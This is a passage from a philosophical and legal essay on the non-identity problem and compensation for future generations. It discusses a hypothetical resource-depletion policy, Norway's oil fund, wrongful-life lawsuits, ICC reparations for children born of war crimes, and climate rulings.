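These sums assume that nobody withdraws money early. If each government in between withdrew 1 per cent of the fund every year, only £1.3 billion would remain for the recipients. If each withdrew 3 per cent, £23 million would remain, or about £2 per recipient.

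Norway has a fund of this kind, which invests its oil revenue partly for the benefit of later Norwegians. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examines it in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). The fund was worth over $1.3 trillion in early 2021, and its rules let the government withdraw up to 3 per cent a year. It had grown despite withdrawals because returns had averaged about 6 per cent and governments had rarely taken out more than they put in. But Finneron-Burns points out that the state can change the law at any time.

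Her main objection is that the money should go to people who are poor now. Future Norwegians will probably be at least as rich as today's, while about 80 per cent of the world's population lives on less than $10 a day. She argues that saving for future Norwegians conflicts with the usual theories of fair distribution, whether they favour equality, priority for the worst off, enough for everyone, or the greatest total welfare.

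This argument is strong against a gift to rich descendants but weaker against Deplete's fund, because the people at 50 are below the decent minimum. And if the planners *owe* them the money, need alone doesn't settle who should get it. A man who owes his neighbour £100 can't cancel the debt by giving £100 to charity. Finneron-Burns notes that Norway's fund is partly meant to compensate later citizens for the oil, but she also cites doubts about whether Norwegians were entitled to all the oil revenue.

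### When does a debt earn interest?

If the planners deposit £190 million and it grows to £10 billion, the interest needs no special justification, because the money is there. If they deposit nothing, it is less clear whether people in 200 years can demand the interest as well as the £190 million.

Cowen (1997), in *Discounting and Restitution*, discusses interest on compensation for past injustices. If settlers stole $1 billion worth of resources 200 years ago, their debt would now be $7.3 billion with interest at 1 per cent, or $17.3 trillion at 5 per cent. One argument for interest is that victims should be compensated for waiting, but Cowen points out that nobody has been waiting for 200 years. A 30-year-old descendant has waited for 30 years at most.

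Another approach is to give the descendants what they would have received without the theft. Cowen argues that this justifies interest only on the money that earlier generations would have saved and passed on. People spend most of what they own. If each of seven generations had spent half of a fortune that would otherwise have grown to £10 billion, only £78 million would have been left.

For Deplete, the size of the shortfall therefore depends on what the planners had a duty to do. If they had a duty to put £190 million in a locked fund, the shortfall is the full £10 billion, since the fund would have held that much. If they only had a duty not to take £190 million from their own children, the shortfall is probably smaller, since most of the money would probably have been spent on other things long before year 200.

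Cowen assumes for simplicity that the same people are born whether the theft takes place or not. In Deplete, we can't assume this about either the original choice or the fund.

### The fund creates a third population

Raising £1.4 billion means higher taxes or less spending on other things. Investing it means some businesses grow and others don't. Over 200 years, these changes affect who is born, just as Deplete does. So the planners have three options, and each leads to different people being born. Suppose the fund is large enough to bring everyone up to the decent minimum.

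| Policy | People alive in 200 years | Welfare level of each |
|---|---|---|
| Conserve | 10 million | 80 |
| Deplete | 10 million different people | 50 |
| Deplete with a fund | 10 million different people again | 60 |

The fund doesn't raise anyone from 50 to 60, because setting it up changes who is born. If the planners set it up, the woman who would have lived at 50 is never born. Nor does the fund make a man who lives at 60 under Deplete better off, because he would never have been born without it.

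The planners could try to avoid this by burying gold in a sealed vault to be opened in year 200. This would disturb people's lives much less, though probably still enough to change who was born. But buried gold earns no interest, so they would have to bury the full £10 billion. A fund can grow only by being invested in the economy, which is also how it changes who exists.

If compensation has to make someone better off than she would have been without it, this rules out paying it in advance. But by the same comparison, the woman at 50 had no loss to make up. Anyone who thinks she has a claim must be using another baseline. On the more promising ones, the fund still matters, but it prevents a wrong instead of repairing one. If everyone has a right to a life at 60, the man at 60 has no complaint. If everyone has a right to a share of natural resources or something equally useful, a large enough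 fund completes his share.

Advance payment is then best understood as a condition on choosing Deplete. A town might let a company open a quarry only if it first deposits the cost of restoring the hillside. Likewise, the planners may choose Deplete only if they provide enough for whoever lives with the results. The fund would not have helped the woman at 50, but that doesn't excuse the planners if they skip it, because their duty was to avoid creating anyone in her position.

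The condition has to hold for each person, not just on average. Hedberg, following the philosopher John Broome, notes that we owe compensation to individuals, so gains to some people don't compensate others.

Even if it meets the condition, Deplete with a fund produces 200 million fewer points of welfare than Conserve, so an impersonal objection remains.

### Paying people who already exist

Things are different once the recipient has been conceived, as with the unpaid debt to Eulah's parents. The fund's trustees could raise a ten-year-old girl's own life from 50 to 60 by spending money on her in year 200.

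Setting up the fund helps to determine who will exist, so the deposit itself doesn't make anyone in the distant future better off. But trustees can later use the money to benefit people who already exist by then, which gives the planners a good reason to leave it.

Announcing the payment in advance could affect who is born, though, just as the deposit did. If the trustees announce that every child born after year 200 will receive £1,000, some couples may have children sooner or later than they otherwise would. An unexpected payment to children who are already alive avoids this problem.

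The same reasoning applies to raids on the fund. If a government empties it in year 150, it harms people who are already alive and would have received money. But most of the people alive in year 200 would not have been born without the raid, so it doesn't make them worse off. They would have to appeal to the decent minimum or to their share of the resources, as the woman at 50 does.

### Does paying in advance make it permissible?

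In Feinberg's example, a backpacker may break into a cabin to survive a blizzard but owes the owner for the damage. Similarly, it might seem that the planners may take the water as long as they pay for it.

Dennis uses a distinction from legal theory between two ways of protecting something. Under a *property rule*, nobody may take it without the holder's consent. Under a *liability rule*, others may take it if they pay what it is worth. Future people can't give or refuse consent now, and many people would die if we stopped using natural resources entirely. Dennis concludes that only a liability rule protects future people's entitlement.

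Lomasky's chapter in Chapman's volume shows how much the backpacker's excuse depends on his need. Lomasky changes the story in several ways:

- The backpacker enjoys danger and goes out *because* a blizzard is coming. He has done this 42 times before, and always pays generously for the damage. Lomasky thinks he wrongs the owner, because he could easily have avoided needing her cabin.
- There is a commercial shelter next door, which costs about ten times as much as repairing the cabin. He must use the shelter if he can afford it. But if it charges 80 per cent of everything he owns and will ever earn, he may break into the cabin.
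- He breaks into the cabin to avoid the shelter's ordinary price, and then pays the owner three times the value of the damage. She ends up better off, but he has still wronged her.

A country that drains its aquifer to end a famine is like Feinberg's backpacker. If it could buy desalinated water at a price it could afford, it should do so, even if draining the aquifer and paying into a fund would be cheaper. A country that drains its aquifer for a slightly higher standard of living is more like the thrill-seeker, and paying generously into a fund would not excuse it.

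The planners might reply that later people would happily accept the money. Lomasky doubts that hypothetical agreement counts. Even if he knew you would let him paint a moustache on your portrait of Kant for $10,000, he couldn't just put the money in your account and start painting.

All this assumes that Deplete infringes a right even when the planners pay. Whether it does depends on what the right is to. If it is a right to a life at 60, a fund that reliably brings everyone up to 60 leaves no infringement to excuse. If it is a right to the water itself, the planners do take something that belongs to others, and Lomasky's limits apply unless Dennis is correct about the liability rule. That rule is plausible for water that people only drink or put on crops, but much less so for a homeland, because no sum equals what its people would lose.

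Payment may also fail to express an apology. Hayenhjelm, in *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, distinguishes compensation that expresses an apology from compensation that only makes up a loss. Feinberg's backpacker can sincerely apologise because he had no reasonable alternative. Planners would find it harder to apologise for something they haven't done yet and could still decide against.

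The fund could also fail. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a war, a crash or a greedy government wipes it out, its chance of surviving 200 years is only about 37 per cent. A bigger deposit wouldn't help, because the recipients would still get nothing if the fund disappeared. If the backpacker leaves £500 on the cabin table and a thief takes it before the owner returns, he hasn't yet paid her, and it seems he should pay again. The planners can't pay again, so the debt would have to fall on the state they acted for, if it still exists.

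## Have courts compensated people who owe their existence to a wrong?

No court has awarded damages for a policy like Deplete, but judges have faced a smaller version of the problem for decades. In a *wrongful-life* suit, a disabled child sues a doctor or other professional whose negligence led to her birth. The defendant did not cause her disability, but she complains that her parents would not have had her if he had given them the right information.

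If a drug injures a child in the womb, she can sue in the ordinary way, because she could have been born without the injury. In a wrongful-life suit, the child could not have been born without the condition she is suing over. Her parents can also sue for their own losses, and courts have been much more willing to compensate the parents than the child.

### New York refuses

New York's highest court decided two of these suits together in *Becker v. Schwartz* (1978). Dolores Becker, who became pregnant at 37, alleged that her doctors never told her that the risk of Down's syndrome was higher at her age or that a test could detect it. In the other case, Hetty Park had lost a baby to kidney disease five hours after the birth. She alleged that she conceived again because her doctors put the chance of a recurrence at "practically nil". Her second child had the same hereditary disease and died at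 two and a half.

Only the Park case closely matches the non-identity problem, because the bad advice led to the child's conception. Becker was already pregnant when her doctors failed to mention the test. But the court treated the two children's claims alike and dismissed both.

Judge Jasen gave two reasons. First, the children had suffered no injury that the law recognised, since whether it is better never to have been born is a question for "the philosophers and the theologians". Second, damages for negligence are supposed to put the claimant in the position she would have been in without it. Without the negligence, these children would not have existed, and Jasen thought the law could not compare an impaired life with nonexistence.

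Judge Fuchsberg agreed with the result but not with the argument that damages could not be measured. He thought the claims failed because no one could show that the children's interests had suffered at all. His argument is better, because juries often put a figure on pain, which has no market price. If the negligence did harm Park's daughter, a rough figure would be better than nothing.

The court's refusal went further than Boonin's argument requires. Park's daughter may have had a life not worth living, and some philosophers think that creating such a life makes the child worse off. The people at 50 can't use that argument, because their lives are worth living.

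### California pays the extra costs

The leading case on the other side is *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982). In September 1976, a hearing specialist examined James and Donna Turpin's daughter Hope and wrongly reported that her hearing was normal. She was totally deaf from a hereditary condition. Before they learned the truth, the Turpins conceived a second daughter that December, Joy, who was also deaf. They alleged that they would not have conceived her if they had known.

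Joy asked for general damages, which cover things like suffering, and for the extra cost of the teaching and hearing equipment she would need. Two years earlier, a lower California court had said that judges need not consider whether such a child would otherwise have existed. Justice Kaus disagreed because Joy had never had a chance to be born with normal hearing. He refused general damages because he thought a jury could not rationally compare life with never existing, though he did not accept that life is always better.

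He did allow the extra costs, which were easy to measure. Parents could already recover such costs, and he thought a child's care should not depend on whether her parents were available to sue. He also relied on a rule that a benefit reduces damages only if it helps the *same* interest that the defendant harmed. Joy's existence let her enjoy life, which counted against a claim for suffering, but it did not pay for her hearing equipment.

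Justice Mosk, dissenting, had reason to call it inconsistent to award Joy damages for her expenses but not for her suffering. If we compare her life with never existing, the negligence caused *all* her expenses, including her food and clothes. The court awarded only the costs that a hearing child would not have had. It therefore compared her with a hearing child when it assessed her expenses, though it had refused to do so for her suffering.

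The award to Joy makes more sense as an extension of her parents' claim. Her parents existed before the examination, and the negligence left their household with costs it would not otherwise have had. Paying Joy directly ensures that someone covers those costs after she grows up, but it doesn't show that the specialist wronged her.

Suppose the shortage under Deplete forces everyone to spend £300 a year on water filters. A court that followed *Turpin* could award that sum to the woman whose life is at 50 and to a woman whose life is at 65. It could not compensate either of them for the gap between her life and a life at 80. But the court could not justify the £300 by pointing to their parents' losses, because their parents would not have existed without Deplete either.

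Most American courts have refused general damages to children who sue over being born. The Illinois decision *Goldberg v. Ruskin* lists such rulings from Alabama, Michigan, New Hampshire, New Jersey and elsewhere. California also barred children from suing their own parents for deciding to have them, though a child there might be able to sue a careless doctor.

### Children born after war crimes

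The International Criminal Court (ICC) can order people it convicts of war crimes and similar offences to repair the harm they caused. Some claimants were born after the crimes, including some who were born because of them.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader, over a 2003 attack on the town of Bogoro and ordered him to pay $1 million. The judges accepted 297 of 341 applicants as victims, according to the ICC's *Decision on the Prosecution Request for Access to the Decision* (2018). International Justice Monitor's *Katanga Loses Appeal Against US$1 Million Reparations Order* (2018) reports that five of the other applicants were born after the attack and said that their parents had passed their trauma on to them. The court calls this *transgenerational harm*.

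Applicants had to prove their claims on the balance of probabilities, meaning that they were more likely true than not. The trial judges thought the five might well be suffering from inherited trauma but found no evidence linking it to the attack on Bogoro. Appeals judges told them to reconsider because they had not explained their reasoning properly. The trial judges rejected the claims again in July 2018. According to ICTJ's *ICC Rejects Victims' Claims of Intergenerational Harm* (2018), they concluded that events before the attack could have contributed to the harm.

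In its *Decision on the Matter of the Transgenerational Harm Alleged by Some Applicants* (2018), the ICC considered two theories of how trauma passes from parent to child. One is that trauma leaves chemical marks that affect how the child's genes work. The other is that traumatised parents behave in ways that disturb the child's emotional development. The court cited research that found unusually low levels of a stress hormone in the children of Holocaust survivors, but it also quoted a researcher who said that more than 500 studies had not explained how trauma could pass genetically.

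The difference matters for the non-identity problem. If the harm comes from upbringing, treating the parents after conception could have prevented it and made the same child better off. If the egg or sperm was already damaged, treatment after conception would have come too late, and earlier treatment would probably have led to a different child.

In 2021 the court ordered reparations from Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander. His soldiers had raped women and girls, some of whom became pregnant. Lawyers for the victims and for Ntaganda argued that children born of rape were *indirect* victims, who suffer because of what happened to someone close to them. The ICC (2021) held that they could be *direct* victims. The mothers' other children could still qualify as indirect victims. The judges hoped that being recognized as direct victims would itself give the children born of rape some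 satisfaction.

The trial judges set Ntaganda's liability at $30 million, to fund collective projects with some individual elements. International Justice Monitor (2021) reported that children born of rape were among the groups given priority. In 2022, appeals judges sent the order back, partly because the trial judges had given no reasons for their approach to transgenerational harm, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Prosecutor vs Bosco Ntaganda, Order Awarding Individual and Collective Reparations*. The trial judges gave their reasons in 2023 and raised the sum to $31.3 million.

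### What the Ongwen judges asked for

The court's largest award came in February 2024, against Dominic Ongwen, a former commander in a Ugandan rebel group called the Lord's Resistance Army. The judges again treated children born of rape, forced marriage and forced pregnancy as direct victims. Other children of victims could claim for transgenerational harm if they showed that:

1. a direct victim suffered harm from a crime for which the court convicted Ongwen;
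2. the child also suffered harm;
3. the child's harm arose from the direct victim's harm; and
4. the direct victim was the child's parent.

The crime also had to be a "but-for" cause of the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. This differs from the test that the woman at 50 fails. Suppose a boy conceived in a rape is depressed because his village shuns him. Without the rape, he would not have existed and so would not have been depressed. The rape is therefore a but-for cause of his depression, even though it did not make him worse off. The judges treat a bad condition as harm and look for its cause, much as Harman does.

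On its own, the but-for test would cover too much, because the rape is also a but-for cause of the leg the boy breaks playing football at 12. The judges therefore also required the crime to be the "proximate" cause, meaning a cause closely enough connected to the harm. This requirement would exclude the broken leg but could still allow the depression.

The award came to about €52.4 million for 49,772 victims, including an estimated 79 children born of the sexual crimes, according to Traldi's *Introductory Note to Situation in Uganda (Prosecutor v. Dominic Ongwen) (Reparations Order)*. Each eligible victim would receive a symbolic €750, about €37 million in total, and another €15 million would pay for rehabilitation programmes. The judges refused to pay more to people who had suffered more, for fear of causing jealousy. They therefore never had to decide how much worse a child's life was than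 some alternative, and the €750 doesn't measure what any of the children lost.

The victims were also far from being paid. Ongwen has no assets, so the court's Trust Fund for Victims has to raise the money. Traldi notes that reportedly no country had contributed by November 2024. Appeals judges confirmed the order in April 2025.

These reparations are collective in form but do not rest on a group right in the narrow sense. The Ntaganda order recognises harm that people suffer as members of a community, but each claimant must have suffered it personally. In Ongwen's case, the "community" that benefits is the set of eligible victims, not the whole of northern Uganda. This approach is closer to Herstein's view that harm to a group matters when it harms particular members.

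### Three kinds of future victim

In *Reparations to Future Generation before the ICC*, Ochi (2025) argues that the court is right to compensate people born after a crime. She divides them into three types and bases each type's claim on a different theory, all of which appear in earlier sections.

| Type of future victim | Basis of the claim | Link the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Meyer's threshold account of harm | From the crime to her own harm |
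| Dependent | Sher's account of later failures to repair | From an earlier victim's harm to her own |
| Community-level | De-Shalit's transgenerational community | From the community's harm to her own |

The division helps because no single theory covers every victim. A child born of rape could be an independent victim, but only if her life falls below the threshold, and Ochi would compensate her only up to that level. The court has set no such limit. A child whose mother never received treatment for trauma fits the dependent type, and her claim doesn't require her life to fall below the threshold.

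But the court's test differs from Sher's account. In *How Can the ICC Balance Perpetual Harm with Finite Justice?*, Ochi tells Harikrishna that a dependent victim must prove both that untreated trauma caused her suffering and that nobody had adequately repaired it. The Ongwen test does not require her to prove the failure to repair. It traces her harm to the original crime, which may also have affected when her parents conceived her. If she can claim only for what happened after her conception, the judges should ask when repair was due and what it would have changed.

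De-Shalit explains why people owe something to later members of their own community, but a war criminal may attack a community he doesn't belong to. A community-level claim against him therefore needs a further argument that damaging a community can wrong its later members. Herstein's account of constitutive harm might provide one for members who are attached to the community.

### When births are the weapon

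Some perpetrators attack a group by deciding what children its women will have. The 1948 Genocide Convention covers measures "intended to prevent births within the group" if the aim is to destroy the group in whole or in part.

The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda interpreted these words in its 1998 judgment against Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a commune called Taba. It listed examples such as forced sterilisation and separating men from women. It also considered societies where children belong to their father's group, in which a man from another group may rape a woman to make her pregnant with a child who will not belong to her group. The judges reasoned that this could be a measure to prevent births within her group, even though it causes a birth. They also thought rape could prevent births by leaving a woman too traumatised to have children later.

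This was a general explanation of the law. Akayesu's conviction for genocide rested on killings and on serious bodily and mental harm, including rape, not on a finding that he had used pregnancy in this way.

The tribunal's example involves at least three possible victims. The woman's claim is the clearest, because the rapist attacked her body and took away her control over whether to have a child. The group may also have a claim. It existed before the attack and would probably have survived without it, so having fewer children of its own can leave it worse off than it would otherwise have been. The non-identity problem does not undermine either claim.

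The non-identity problem does arise for the child, who would not exist without the rape. The wrong to the group can't simply pass to him, since the attacker's plan was for him not to belong to it. He is also not the injury the group suffered. If his mother's people accept him, the plan has partly failed, but the attack was still a crime because that depends on what the attacker intended.

The child may have complaints of his own about what happens to him after he is born. A witness in Ongwen's trial said that her husband had rejected the child she had in captivity, who now lived with her parents. Such rejection can make an existing child worse off, but his complaint is against the people who reject him. Holding the rapist responsible as well requires an argument like the one the ICC used.

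The Rwanda tribunal could not order compensation for any of these victims. Its judgment supports the idea that someone can wrong a group through births, but it gives no guidance on what the group would be owed.

### How environmental rulings treat future people

Courts that deal with climate change have mostly protected future people without deciding that they have rights.

In *California v. BP*, Oakland and San Francisco sued five oil companies on behalf of the people of California to make them pay into a fund for sea walls and other protection against rising seas. Future residents would have benefited, but the cities already existed, and their claim did not depend on any right of unborn people. In 2018 Judge William Alsup accepted the science of climate change but dismissed the case, saying that the political branches of government should address the problem.

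Alsup also emphasised that everyone had benefited from the industrial growth that oil and coal made possible. This resembles the reply that the woman at 50 has gained from Deplete overall. Under the rule in *Turpin*, such a general benefit would not reduce damages for a flooded street, since it didn't help the interest that the flood harmed. But Alsup was asking whether the companies had acted unreasonably in the first place, which allows a wider weighing of harms and benefits. His ruling has little force as a precedent because an appeals court set it aside in 2020, finding that he had not established his authority to hear the case.

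Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled more favorably for its claimants in March 2021. Young people, among others, had challenged a law that set targets for cutting emissions only up to 2030. The court reasoned that Germany could emit only a limited amount of carbon dioxide if it was to meet its climate goals. The law would allow the country to use up most of this amount by 2030, so later cuts would have to be drastic. Since almost everything people do still causes emissions, such cuts would severely restrict the claimants' freedom. The court ordered parliament to set targets for the years after 2030.

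The claimants were alive, so the non-identity problem did not affect their case. The court said that people not yet born do not yet have fundamental rights, either as individuals or as whole generations. But Germany's constitution also gives the state a duty to protect the natural foundations of life, out of responsibility towards future generations. The court treated this as a duty that nobody has a right to claim. The ruling therefore protected future people through both the rights of the living and this duty.

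Two international courts gave advisory opinions on climate change in July 2025. The United Nations General Assembly had asked the International Court of Justice what states owed to others, including "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations". The court said that states must take future generations' interests into account when carrying out their existing obligations. It used fairness between generations to interpret those obligations, not to create separate rights for future people.

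Under the opinion, a state that breaches its obligations may have to pay compensation if the link between the breach and the damage is sufficiently direct and certain. African Law Matters' *Future African Generations and Intergenerational Climate Justice* connects the opinion with reparations for African descendants, citing the rule that a responsible state must make full reparation. But full reparation needs a baseline, and if that baseline is the situation that would have existed without the breach, people whom the emissions helped bring into existence face the same difficulty as Joy Turpin.

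The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went furthest by recognising a human right to a healthy climate. This right protects each person individually and also protects the shared interest of present and future generations, so future people are covered by a right and don't merely benefit from a duty. The court did not say whether the right belongs to a generation as a group or to many individuals together, and it did not have to work out what anyone would be owed.

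### The legal case against rights for future generations

In *Against Future Generations* (2022), the legal scholar Stephen Humphreys argued that talk about future generations draws attention away from people climate change is already harming. Money that a government saves for people living 200 years from now can't be spent on people today. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues replied in *In Defence of Future Generations* (2023), drawing partly on Indigenous and other non-Western traditions in which living and future people belong to one community.

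The two concerns often support the same policy, since cutting emissions helps both groups. When they conflict, as in Deplete, the critics are right that calling something a right doesn't settle who should come first. The same is true of rights among the living. When a hospital can't treat everyone at once, the patients it doesn't treat still have rights.

Another criticism is that the number of claimants has no natural limit. Harikrishna asked Ochi how a criminal's liability could stay in proportion to his crime if it extended to every later generation. Ochi suggested that a court could limit payment to people alive when it makes the reparations order, and added that a memorial can serve people born later. She presented the cut-off as a practical limit rather than a claim that people born afterwards suffer no injustice. The cut-off would work for a war crimes trial, but it would exclude nearly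 everyone Deplete affects, since the harm begins after two centuries.

Critics also ask who could speak for people who do not exist yet, since a government or campaign group might present its own preferences as theirs. The usual reply is that courts already deal with this problem. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to challenge logging licences on behalf of themselves and unborn generations. Under an English law of 1958, a court can approve changes to a trust on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, normally only if the change benefits them.

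The English example shows that unborn people can be represented, but not that they have a claim on the planet. As with Mia's trust, a judge can protect unborn beneficiaries only if something such as a will or a law has already given them a share.

### From court decisions to moral conclusions

Counting judgments can't settle whether Deplete wrongs anyone. Courts refuse claims for reasons unrelated to whether the defendant wronged the claimant. Alsup's ruling was set aside over a question about his authority, and the five applicants in the Katanga case lost for lack of evidence. Courts also award money for reasons other than a wrong to the recipient. *Turpin* partly protects families from the cost of care, so a judge who denied that Joy was a victim could still support the award.

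These cases count against the idea that compensation *makes no sense* unless we compare the claimant's life with never existing. Judges have identified extra costs, divided a symbolic sum equally and traced a child's suffering to a crime, all without making that comparison. A philosopher may object that some of these payments are really welfare or recognition, but she then has to explain what they lack that compensation requires. Saying that the claimant would not otherwise exist doesn't explain this, because it only repeats the point that the judges set aside.

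The ICC cases also provide some evidence about what people find believable. Even Ntaganda's lawyers accepted that children born of rape could be victims, and disputed only what kind of victim they were. Those who deny that these children have any claim against the rapist must explain why their denial seems so hard to accept. Part of the explanation may be that we are reacting to the terrible wrong done to the mothers, or to the children's need for help. But the ICC judges separated the children's harm from their mothers' and still considered it a reason for reparations.

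Ongwen had 13 children with the women he abused, and ten were born outside the period the charges covered. Under the order, the circumstances of a child's birth make that child a direct victim only if the child was born of the crimes for which the court convicted him. The dates in the charges therefore limit who has that status, but they don't affect whether he wronged those ten.
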